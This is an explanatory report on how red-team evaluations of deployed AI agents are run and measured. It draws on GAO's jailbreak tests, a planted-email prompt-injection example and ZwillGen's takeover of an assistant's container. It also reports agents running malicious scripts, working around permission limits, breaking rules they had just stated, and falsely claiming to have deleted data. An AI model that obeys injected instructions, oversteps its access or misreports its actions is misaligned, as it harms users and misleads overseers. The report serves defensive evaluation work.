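# Red-Team Evaluation of Deployed AI Systems with Baselines and Replayable Records

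## What is a red-team evaluation of a deployed AI system?

A red-team evaluation tests an AI system by deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. The attackers, called the red team, may be employees, hired specialists, members of the public or other AI programs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the practice broadly as methodically probing a system's safety and security as an adversary would. A deployed system is the one people use, including the model and the instructions, tools, permissions, filters and data it works with. Some of these systems can now read company email and run commands, so they may fail by leaking a file as well as by writing something offensive.

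Red teaming is older than computing. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to those colours, while *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the red to the Soviet Union. The usage became established during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with a red Soviet side and a blue American one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems.

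*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red teaming to AI, but few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which flaws matter, who should look for them or how to report them. The six exercises they compared also differed in goals, staffing and access. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, an international specification registered in April 2025 and listed as in development, is meant to supply common definitions and methods.

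### The model and the system around it

In much AI red teaming, a person tests a model by typing requests and checking whether the replies contain anything they should not. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a red team for a language model looks for harmful text, while a red team for an agent looks for a harmful action, which may take a sequence of inputs across several tools and sessions to produce.

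Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, drafts replies, searches the shared drive and can send files. The assistant is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it each new email. When the model outputs a request to send a file, the harness sends the file and returns the result to the model. The environment is everything the assistant can read or change during a run, which here means the mailbox, the drive, the address book and the account it logs in with.

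A red team needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access and knowledge they have, and what counts as success. For the assistant, it might describe an outsider who can email any employee, who knows that the firm uses an assistant but has never seen its instructions, and who succeeds if a confidential file reaches an address outside the firm. This outsider cannot talk to the assistant directly, but they can send an email that looks like a supplier's routine query and includes a passage telling the assistant to forward a contract. If the assistant obeys, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that gets an AI system to follow instructions hidden in content it was only supposed to read.

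The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted email into a single input.

Testing the model alone would not settle what happens at the firm. The model might act on the planted passage every time, but no contract would leave if the account cannot send mail to outside addresses. Or the model might refuse every suspicious request in a chat window, then forward the contract when the request appears partway through a long morning of emails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex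 ones.

Some failures have little to do with the model, and a better model would not fix them. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four such faults that the company's red team found repeatedly during six months of assessing agents: no control over who could use the agent, tools that allowed arbitrary code to run, no limits on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys in plain text where the agent could read them.

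### Findings and rates

A red-team exercise needs different evidence to show that a failure can happen (a finding) than to estimate how often it happens (a rate).

A red team needs only one real case to establish a finding, such as getting the assistant to send a single contract to an outside address. The team must show that the file really left, that the assistant had the permissions it has in daily use, and that the attackers kept to the access in the threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof", valuable for finding failures that nobody had thought to look for.

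The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, produced four such findings in spring 2026. Without telling the developers, its staff tried to get plans for terrorist attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO tested each product once, using two products for each of two kinds of attack, and got a plan in under 12 hours each time. GAO consulted experts, who judged the results viable. The tests show that each product, as sold that spring, could fail in this way. Four successes in four tests do not establish a failure rate of 100%, and the tests cannot be used to rank the products because they did not all face the same scenario.

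In this case, the safeguards' apparent success depends on whether one looks at responses to individual prompts or at whether the investigators reached their goal. Representatives of one company said that, of more than 300 GAO prompts, a third drew benign answers, a third drew refusals and a third were redirected toward something less harmful. Judged by individual prompts, the safeguards seem to be working. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted, which is the result that matters to a patient person with a single goal.

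Similarly, an attack success rate is the share of attack *goals* judged to have been met, under a stated number of attempts per goal. The red team at the firm might pick 50 confidential files, allow itself ten emails per file, and obtain 15, for a rate of 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues say the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks.

The attack success rate also rises with the number of attempts, even if nothing about the system changes. If a single email works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K emails works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of working, therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses to each request in which to find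 a success, while the second had one. When CAISI repeated five attacks on an agent 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The success rate also depends on the effort put into the attacks. CAISI tested agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) in AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated mail, travel, chat and banking tools. In the simulated workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

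The judge is the person, model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the office assistant, a program could check the log of outgoing mail for the contract, whereas a model that reads only the assistant's replies might count "I have sent the file" as a success even if the email failed to send. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which exactly half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system the judge's errors are more often missed successes, and on the second they are more often failed attacks counted as successes. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, even though the systems are equally safe.

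Even a perfect judge cannot make up for badly chosen goals. The same researchers reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly broke the OpenAI policy at issue, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Findings and rates from the same data can also support different conclusions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so the finding is the same for all 13. But the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which would matter to a firm choosing a model for its office assistant. The firm still would not know how likely the assistant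 is to leak a file next month, which depends on how many outsiders try and how hard.

### Why a screenshot or a percentage is not enough

A reader cannot judge whether a deployed system is safe from a screenshot of one failure or from a percentage alone. If the firm's red team circulates a screenshot of the assistant agreeing to send a contract to a stranger, a reader cannot see whether the contract was sent, what instructions the assistant had, or whether the red team had first loosened the assistant's permissions. If the team circulates only "30%", the reader needs to know the number of attempts, the threat model and the judge, and even then may not know whether 30% is high.

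That last gap calls for a baseline, which is the rate or behaviour in the same environment against which a red-team result is compared. For the office assistant, one baseline is how often it sends a confidential file to the wrong address when nobody is attacking it. Another kind of baseline is what a person could do without an AI model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that GAO had not established this, and so had no measure of how much the chatbots added. GAO had conceded part of this. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes its report as saying that the details were not novel and that many were available on the internet, but that plans which could have taken weeks or months took hours. Anthropic's objection applies to the figure of weeks or months, which is an estimate.

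A reader who doubts the result itself needs a trace, the ordered record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results and state changes. The office assistant's trace would contain the planted email, the model's call for the contract, the harness sending it, and the mail server's confirmation. Replaying a run means using its trace to rescore it, re-execute its actions, or let the model decide again from the same state. With the trace and a copy of the mailbox, a second team could check that the contract was sent and see whether the assistant would send it again.

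Outsiders can seldom reproduce a red-team evaluation. Feffer and colleagues include reproducibility among their questions for planners, but organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases they studied. Withholding details is sometimes justified. GAO kept its prompts private for safety reasons and did not disclose which product received which scenario, so the public cannot repeat its tests. OpenAI reviewed the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused the prompts behind three earlier responses that had fallen short of company policy. This is evidence about the newer model and does not change the finding about the spring product.

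### Red teaming the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has become too narrow. They say it began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. AI companies kept the adversarial part and applied it mostly to models they had already built. They propose "micro-level" red teaming of the model alongside "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system, through seven stages that run from the first idea to retirement. At the firm, a macro-level team would examine things that an attack success rate doesn't measure, starting with whether the assistant needs to be able to send files. It would also ask who notices when a file goes out, and what happens to the stored mail once the firm drops the product.

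They also want organisations to pair red teaming with ordinary testing. Here they follow CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which treats AI red teaming as one part of the broader testing, evaluation, verification and validation of software. They want the tests to go beyond single prompts and cover sustained use by different kinds of people, as well as slower effects such as changes in how users behave.

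The paper argues from history and systems theory and reports no experiment comparing whole-system red teams with model-only ones. Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to such probabilistic systems. A team whose remit runs from the business case to the deletion of backups will also struggle to write down one threat model or count successes against it. The narrower claim, that a test should cover the system as people use it, is easier to accept, and the faults that NVIDIA kept finding outside the model support it. Ordinary testing also has a more immediate use, which is to show how often the system fails without an attack. If the office assistant misdirects two files in a hundred on a normal day, a red team that sees three in a hundred misdirected has little evidence that its attack works, but it would not know this without the ordinary test.

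## How is a red-team exercise run?

A red-team exercise starts with an agreement about what the team may attack and should end with a second round of attacks on the repaired system. The choices people make at every stage in between can change the result, so two competent teams could test the same office assistant in the same week and report very different attack success rates.

### Scope and threat model

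The client and the red team begin by setting ground rules. ZwillGen, a US law firm that also tests AI products, lists the rules it settles in advance in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). They cover the test accounts, the data the testers may touch, the actions they may not take, the conditions for stopping, and the procedure for reporting an urgent finding. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends also describing the attacker in writing, including whether the attacker is an insider, which tools they can reach, and whether they may also deceive people.

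The scope limits what the exercise can find. A team told to test "the AI" at the firm might spend two weeks sending the assistant malicious emails and never look at the web server behind it. In *hacking ai agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how they reviewed a large company's publicly accessible assistant and found the address of an internal interface in the code of its web page. A scope limited to prompts would have excluded this discovery. They write that the worst vulnerabilities in such products often have nothing to do with prompt injection. One review can't establish how often that is true.

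The threat model also has to specify a harm that somebody can check for. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. For example, "No file from the contracts folder reaches an address outside the firm" is much easier to test than "The assistant respects confidentiality."

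*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes 46 attack scenarios this way, for ten open-source agent applications. Each scenario fixes the application, its starting state, the security policy, the attacker's goal and permitted actions, and a program that checks the outcome. In one scenario, a shopping agent works for a customer, and the policy forbids it from giving the customer's account and order details to an outside seller. The attacker plays the seller, may post a product review, and succeeds if the agent emails them those details. The checking program searches the outgoing mail for real customer data. Each scenario leaves the wording of the attack open, so different attackers can pursue the same goal and their results can still be compared.

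### A live system, a staging copy or a sandbox

The team then needs a system to attack. The live system is the one customers use, with every filter and limit the company has added, which is why the US investigators who got terror plans out of four chatbots tested live products. But a successful attack on a live agent does real damage, and the firm would be unlikely to let its red team send real contracts to strangers. The company may also change the live product halfway through the test.

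A staging copy runs the same software with test accounts and invented data. A sandbox also replaces outside services with simulated ones, which the team can restore to the same starting point after every run. Shadow mode is a compromise in which the agent works on real inputs while the software blocks its outgoing actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends it as a stage after red teaming, partly because it shows how the agent handles real work before its actions can affect anything. At the firm, the assistant would read the real morning mail, and the software would log its attempts to send files instead of carrying them out.

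A sandbox can leave out something that matters. The test will overstate the risk if the simulated mail server accepts every address while the real one blocks outside recipients, and understate it if the simulated address book lacks a feature that an attacker could exploit. Zhou and colleagues try to limit this problem by keeping each application's own code and replacing only the services around it. Their trading agent places orders with a simulated broker, and their email agent uses an imitation of Gmail.

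Good copies take a lot of labor and money to build. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes more than 50 simulated environments with over 6,000 scenarios. The project took 17 red-teaming experts about 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost roughly $120,000 in model fees.

Simulated tools can also be faulty. The audit in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found several that were in AgentDojo, the public test suite that CAISI used. AgentDojo's car-rental tool confirms the end time of a booking but doesn't store it. A banking tool reports that it has updated a scheduled payment even when it has ignored a request to stop the payment recurring. An attack that aimed to stop a victim's regular payments would therefore fail even if the agent complied, but it would look successful in the agent's log.

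A red team has to let an attack finish before resetting the sandbox, and an attack may span several sessions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, tells testers to restore the environment and clear caches between trials, since one attack can otherwise contaminate the next. But some attacks depend on the agent's memory. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests separately whether an attacker can plant an instruction in files that an agent keeps between sessions, and whether the agent later acts on such an instruction. The coding agent Codex failed in 65% of the cases on both tests. A red team that wiped the office assistant's memory after every email would miss these attacks.

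### Access given to the attackers

An attacker may talk to an agent directly or may only be able to leave text where the agent will read it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of figures comparing these routes, from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. For attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The participants chose their own routes and tasks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the route. Still, a team that tried only direct attacks would have missed the more successful route.

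The results also depend on what feedback the attackers receive. The outsider in the firm's threat model sends an email and sees only whether a contract comes back. If the red team can watch the assistant's tool calls, it can find out which sentence of the email the assistant ignored and rewrite that sentence. This is sensible for finding faults quickly, but the resulting rate applies to an attacker who is better informed than the outsider. Zhou and colleagues give the evaluator administrative access to inspect the system but limit the attacker to the interfaces that the scenario permits.

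### Specialists

A small team of specialists can start from one weakness and test how much further access it gives them. In July 2026 ZwillGen described an assessment of a consumer assistant, sold for everyday personal, business and household tasks, in an article that Mondaq republished. The testers used only the chat window available to every customer. The assistant would run commands on its own server when asked, so they had a foothold before doing anything that looked like an attack. When it lacked administrator rights or could not reach the outside network, it tried one workaround after another, and the testers gained full control of the cloud container it ran in. They then found that its safety instructions were in ordinary text files that the assistant's own account could edit. They deleted the instructions and had the assistant survey its environment and write a plan for attacking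 it.

The testers didn't carry out that plan, because they regarded the fact that the assistant would write it as the finding. They also had the assistant compose an email designed to hijack another user's agent, as a proof of concept. So the account supports the claim that an ordinary customer could take over the assistant's own backend, but gives weaker support to the claim that the team turned the product into a weapon against other customers. Outsiders can check little of the account, because it does not name the product and the version on ZwillGen's site since 28 August replaces the case with patterns from several assessments.

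The case is more believable because it includes three of the four faults that NVIDIA's red team kept finding in agents: a tool that ran arbitrary code, no effective limit on outgoing connections, and credentials that the agent could read. A test that only graded the assistant's replies would have missed all three.

ZwillGen's later text explains part of the method. The testers give the agent an objective, withhold part of the route to it, and put controlled obstacles in the way. They watch whether the agent asks for guidance, stops, or treats the obstacle as a technical problem to solve. The result is a finding and the steps that led to it, and it doesn't measure how often the agent would behave that way. It depends heavily on the testers' skill and on how long they keep going.

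### Automated attackers

Software can run far more attacks than a specialist team. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built at their security company, Dreadnode. It takes a goal in plain language, chooses attack methods, runs them and scores the replies. They tried it on Meta's Llama Scout model with 68 goals that included malware and discriminatory text. The agent used three methods that revise a request over many tries, combined with ways to disguise the request, such as role play or another language. In about three hours it completed 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries.

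The paper reports a success rate of 85%, which matches its 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. But it classes only 401 of the attacks as full jailbreaks, meaning that the model did what it was asked, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. If each finding comes from a separate attack, at least 152 findings must be refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings with the lowest severity grade. Counting only full jailbreaks lowers the rate to 59.5%, which is still a bad result for Llama Scout. Both rates are shares of attacks, and neither measures the share of the 68 goals that the agent reached.

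The same model, Kimi K2, served as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges have biases and failures, and their software lets a person overrule any verdict and then recalculates the totals. They also acknowledge that no catalogue of attacks is complete, that they used only part of their own, and that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's. They say a full assessment takes days.

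Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) reports that the attacking agent sometimes refused to build an attack because its underlying model judged the operator's goal to be harmful. An operator who missed these refusals could mistake an untested attack for one the target had resisted. Help Net Security also points out that a high attack success rate against a mid-size model from April 2025 is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The target was also a model on its own, with no mailbox to search or files to leak.

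An attack on a complete agent also has to reach the agent. A planted email has to get through the spam filter, and the assistant then has to open it. When an automated testing service finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attack or the attack may never have arrived. Zhou and colleagues built *GreyZone* to test these services for that reason, and they do not treat a timeout or a failed delivery as evidence that the agent resisted. The firm therefore has to check in the trace that the assistant read the planted passage before counting the attempt as a failed attack.

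Some newer tools are designed to fit their attacks to the target. *X-AgentRed* (2026) maps how an agent's tools depend on one another across services, then builds attacks from combinations of them. When an attack gets stuck, the program revises it based on where it stopped. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that stock jailbreaks are the wrong test for agents, because the worst outcomes are actions. The company sells AI security, but the ZwillGen case supports the argument.

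### Public competitions

A competition brings in many people who think differently. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes and sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Zou and colleagues, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Participants got immediate feedback but did not know which model they were attacking.

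The success rate depends on the unit counted. About 3.4% of attempts worked. The organisers' own rate, which divides successes by user sessions, averaged 12.7%. Participants got every model to show every targeted behaviour, a rate of 100%. A firm deciding whether a determined attacker could get through would look at the last figure, while the rate per session is more useful for comparing models.

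Even that comparison is rough, because the prizes affected how competitors attacked. Gray Swan rewarded speed and being first, but also the total number of successes, which gave competitors a reason to repeat whatever worked. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate. In a more controlled test, they tried a selected set of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. One query produced violations for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. Because every attack in the set had already succeeded against some model, the results show how vulnerable models are to proven attacks, not to the average attempt.

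Gray Swan has since held further rounds. The contest with 13 models that CAISI helped to analyse covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and agents with simpler tools. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A team with little time could therefore start with attacks that have beaten a strong model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest against production agent harnesses, the software that customers use. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. The size is hard to judge from outside, but attacking production software removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 results, which was that they came from simulated tools.

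### Attacks written for the target

The best attackers in all these exercises use adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to what the target does. The alternative is a fixed list of attacks written earlier for another system. The rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests on AgentDojo shows how much results can differ between the two approaches.

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich built, gives the agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's messages, in one of four simulated settings. The suite can run the task in a clean environment and then again with a prompt injection. Programs then check the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists 629 cases in the suite and notes that it reports both measures. Both are necessary because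 an agent that refused to open any email would avoid the injections in them but would also fail to summarise the day's messages.

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its evaluation in January 2025. Its staff first spent several days fixing and extending the suite. According to the record for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the original project has since adopted most of the bug fixes. The staff also added more serious attacker goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying out all of a user's cloud files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. They often got the agent to do all of these.

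The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. The red teamers wrote their new attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the tasks they had set aside, so the increase did not come only from fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, even though the red teamers had not written them for those settings.

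The 11% accurately measured how one agent handled one set of old attacks. It would have been a poor guide to what a motivated attacker could do, and a reader couldn't have known that from the number alone. The evaluation covers a single model that is now two years old, so the 81% doesn't show how current agents would perform, but the lesson about method doesn't depend on the model.

CAISI also examined five of the attacker's tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. Some succeeded far more often than the 57% average. The agent often ran malicious scripts, which is alarming because a script can enable further attacks. It stole files in bulk much less often, though even one such theft would be disastrous for the victim. An average gives these tasks equal weight even though some do far more harm than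 others.

Repeated attempts also helped far more on some tasks than on others. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 attempts would be practically certain. The average reached only 80%, so at least one task must have remained difficult even with repeated attempts. A red team should therefore report the success rate for each task before and after repeated attempts.

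### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Neither the agent's account nor the attacker's is a reliable way to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information while the data remained accessible. Attackers have reasons to overclaim, especially if there is a prize, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the successes reported by automated services may not be real violations.

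A judge model reads the record of the attack and gives a verdict. This may be the only practical way to assess harmful text at scale, since no simple program can tell whether a set of instructions would help a criminal. Gray Swan used AI judges for the first decision and let participants appeal to human experts. The organisers applied a stricter AI judge before reusing any attacks in their benchmark. The judge's mistakes directly distort the success rate, particularly when the judge sees only the conversation.

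A state check is a program that inspects the environment for the harm itself after the run, for example by searching the firm's outgoing mail for the contract. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on a computer's files, counts an attack as successful only if the evidence confirms its effect. Agreeing to a harmful request or trying to carry it out is not enough. When a tool's output doesn't show what happened, the evaluators also check the operating system's log of programs and network connections.

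Someone has to write a state check for each goal, and it detects only the outcomes that person anticipated. A program that searches outgoing mail will miss a contract that the assistant pastes into a calendar invitation. The check also needs the state from before the run. If the attacker's goal is to delete a file and the file was already missing, a check that uses only the final state will wrongly record a success.

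### REDAgentBench

In *REDAgentBench*, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply state checks on a large scale. The team came from Alibaba Cloud and three universities, according to Sečkár's *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli*. The team wrote 1,661 attack cases for agents working in a sandbox with a workspace, email, a browser, a bank and external files. The attack is in the user's request in 761 cases, targets the platform the agent runs on in 500, and arrives through outside data or tools in 400.

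Each simulated service keeps its own records. After a run, the evaluators use these records and the state of the environment before and after the run to decide whether the harm occurred. They count evidence such as a changed file, a completed payment or a disclosed password, but not what the agent wrote about its actions.

The team tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with three harnesses (Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw). The attacks succeeded 65.69% of the time on average. This average combines quite different threat models, and the user is the attacker in nearly half of the cases, so it doesn't measure the chance that an outsider could hijack an agent by email.

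The harness alone made a difference. With the same Qwen model, agents carried out the harm in 69.9% of cases under Hermes and 61.1% under Codex. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports a similar finding by the security company Lasso. For OpenClaw, Daniel Vaughan's write-up of the paper gives 1,001 harmful outcomes and a rate of 66.6%, but 1,001 is only 60.3% of 1,661. Either some of OpenClaw's runs did not count or one of the numbers is wrong, so it is unclear whether OpenClaw did better or worse than Codex.

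The most useful result for planning an exercise is that the transcripts alone understated harm rates by 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points compared with the state checks. The agents had done things that left no clear sign in the transcripts, so a red team that relied on them would have counted those attacks as failures.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule. In 510 of 2,846 confirmed violations, or 17.92%, the agent had stated the relevant rule before it acted. In 156 of these, it had also acknowledged that the action was forbidden or that it lacked permission. These numbers are less reliable than the counts of harm, because the team had to use a judge model to assess what an agent had understood, whereas a service's receipt can prove that money moved. Sečkár notes that the violations all came from one Alibaba model and that the judge was another Alibaba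 model.

### Report, repair and retest

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a framework in which each finding comes with a title, a type of risk, a severity, a suggested repair, and the exact exchange that established it, so that an engineer can act on it. The report also gives the total number of dialogues, so a reader can see how much effort a success took.

ZwillGen separates conventional security holes from unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the software coordinates the agent, and product decisions that have security consequences. These problems need different repairs. An exposed server needs a patch, while a model that never stops retrying may need further training. If users approve a long chain of actions with one click, the approval screen needs to change. How a red team classifies a finding can therefore determine which department fixes it and whether the repair addresses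 the cause. Suppose the office assistant forwards a contract because of a planted email. The firm could train the model to ignore such passages or stop the assistant's account from sending files outside the firm. Only the second would still work if the next attacker found better wording.

The retest should start with several runs of the original attack, because one failed attempt may be luck. The office assistant's red team then needs time to study the repair and try to get around it, under the same threat model and with a comparable number of attempts. Repeating only the old attacks can make a system look safer than it is. In CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model looked much safer until the attackers were allowed to adapt. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three of the government's earlier results came from a test that only repeated old prompts.

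Chen and colleagues' experiment with reminders is a well-designed retest of the simpler sort. They reran cases in which agents had done harm, adding either a reminder of the specific rule that applied, a general prompt for the agent to remind itself, or neutral text. The specific reminder cut confirmed violations by 74.19 percentage points, the general prompt helped moderately, and the neutral text made no meaningful difference. The improvement therefore did not come simply from adding words or rerunning the cases. But the attacks stayed the same throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment how long the benefit would last once attackers knew about the reminder. In deployment, somebody would also have to supply the right rule at the right moment, which is easier in a test where the evaluators already know which rule the agent is about to break.

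The retest should include ordinary work too. A filter that stops every planted email may also stop the supplier's genuine invoices, and staff who find the assistant useless will look for a way around the filter. A simple check, based on AgentDojo's clean runs, is to give the repaired assistant the same legitimate tasks as before and count how many it still completes.

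## Why does the same model fail more often in one environment than in another?

An attack on an agent has to get through several stages before it does harm. For the office assistant to leak a contract, the planted email must reach the model, the model must follow it, and the file must leave the firm. Suppose half of the planted emails get past the spam filter, the model follows 40% of the ones it reads, and the mail server delivers every outgoing email. The attack then works 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 20% of the time. If the firm stops the assistant's account from emailing strangers, the rate falls to zero, although the model still follows 40% of the planted emails it reads.

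The 40% can change too, because a model's behaviour depends on what else it is reading and what it is able to do. *BrowserART* (2025), an early test of this, found that models that refused harmful requests in a chat window complied more often when they operated a web browser as agents. The firm therefore can't use a model's refusal rate in chat for the calculation above.

### The harness and its tools

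The harness controls what the model sees before each step. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two settings of one harness on three sets of coding tasks. One setting kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. Switching settings changed how often the same model completed the tasks, with no attacker involved.

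*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested GPT-5.2 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the open-source OpenClaw, using the same prepared attacks on both. When the user was the attacker, the attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time in the OpenAI harness and 38.6% in OpenClaw. When a third party was the attacker, the rates were 46.7% and 35.6%. OpenClaw completed nearly as many ordinary tasks (78.5% against 80.5%), so a general failure at tasks doesn't explain its lower attack success rates. The gap varied by type of work. For third-party attacks on office workflows, the rate was 63.1% in the OpenAI harness and 26.1% in OpenClaw, but in legal work the rates barely differed.

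The comparison probably makes OpenClaw look better than it is. The researchers developed the attacks against an agent that ran GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI harness, so the attacks were fitted to that harness rather than to OpenClaw. An attacker who studied OpenClaw for as long might narrow the gap.

The gap may be partly due to how each harness handles tool calls. The researchers often saw agents in the OpenAI harness carry out a harmful action and only then refuse the request. They suspect this happens because the harness lets the model issue several tool calls at once, before it has seen the result of the first. OpenClaw makes the calls one at a time, which gives the model a chance to stop.

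Tools can also bring in attacks, since the model reads a description of each tool and tends to trust it. With GPT-5.4, attacks through "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks through outside data such as emails. In OpenClaw, attacks through poisoned tools succeeded 21.1% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 63.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DTap credits OpenClaw with strong safeguards against these attacks based on the 21.1% rate, compared with 63.4% for Google's harness. The difference was much smaller when GPT-5.2 ran in both OpenClaw and the OpenAI harness, with rates of 42.9% and 50.1%.

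A harness can also make a model more dangerous by letting it do more. In *HarnessAudit*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 ordinary tasks, with rules about which tools and records each agent could use and what it could tell other agents. They scored compliance with these rules from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 in OpenClaw and 0.53 in Claude Code, its own developer's harness. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in OpenClaw but 0.34 in OpenAI's Codex, although it completed more of the work in Codex. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions there. Teams of agents also followed the rules on tools less well than single agents, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.91.

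Many of these violations wouldn't show in the agent's final answer, because an agent can open a forbidden record and still finish the task correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore collect their evidence where the agent can't edit it. Their software logs every tool call, record access and message between agents, and it copies the state of the environment before and after the run. The evaluators load the detailed scoring rules only after the run, so the agent can't find out in advance what will count against it.

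The counts of violations are fairly trustworthy because programs check them against fixed rules. The overall scores are weaker evidence, both because they depend partly on judgments by GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested, and because the paper gives the best overall score as 0.32 in its text but 0.41 in its results table.

### When a broken connection looks like safety

TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Lasso compared harnesses from the attacker's side. Five models acted as attackers, each in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source deepagents. In each harness, each model tried 20 missions five times, for 1,000 runs in all. One mission, for example, was to extract a patient's data from a simulated healthcare application. Lasso kept the attacker's prompt and the targets the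 same, and told the attacker to use a single tool, which sent a message to the target.

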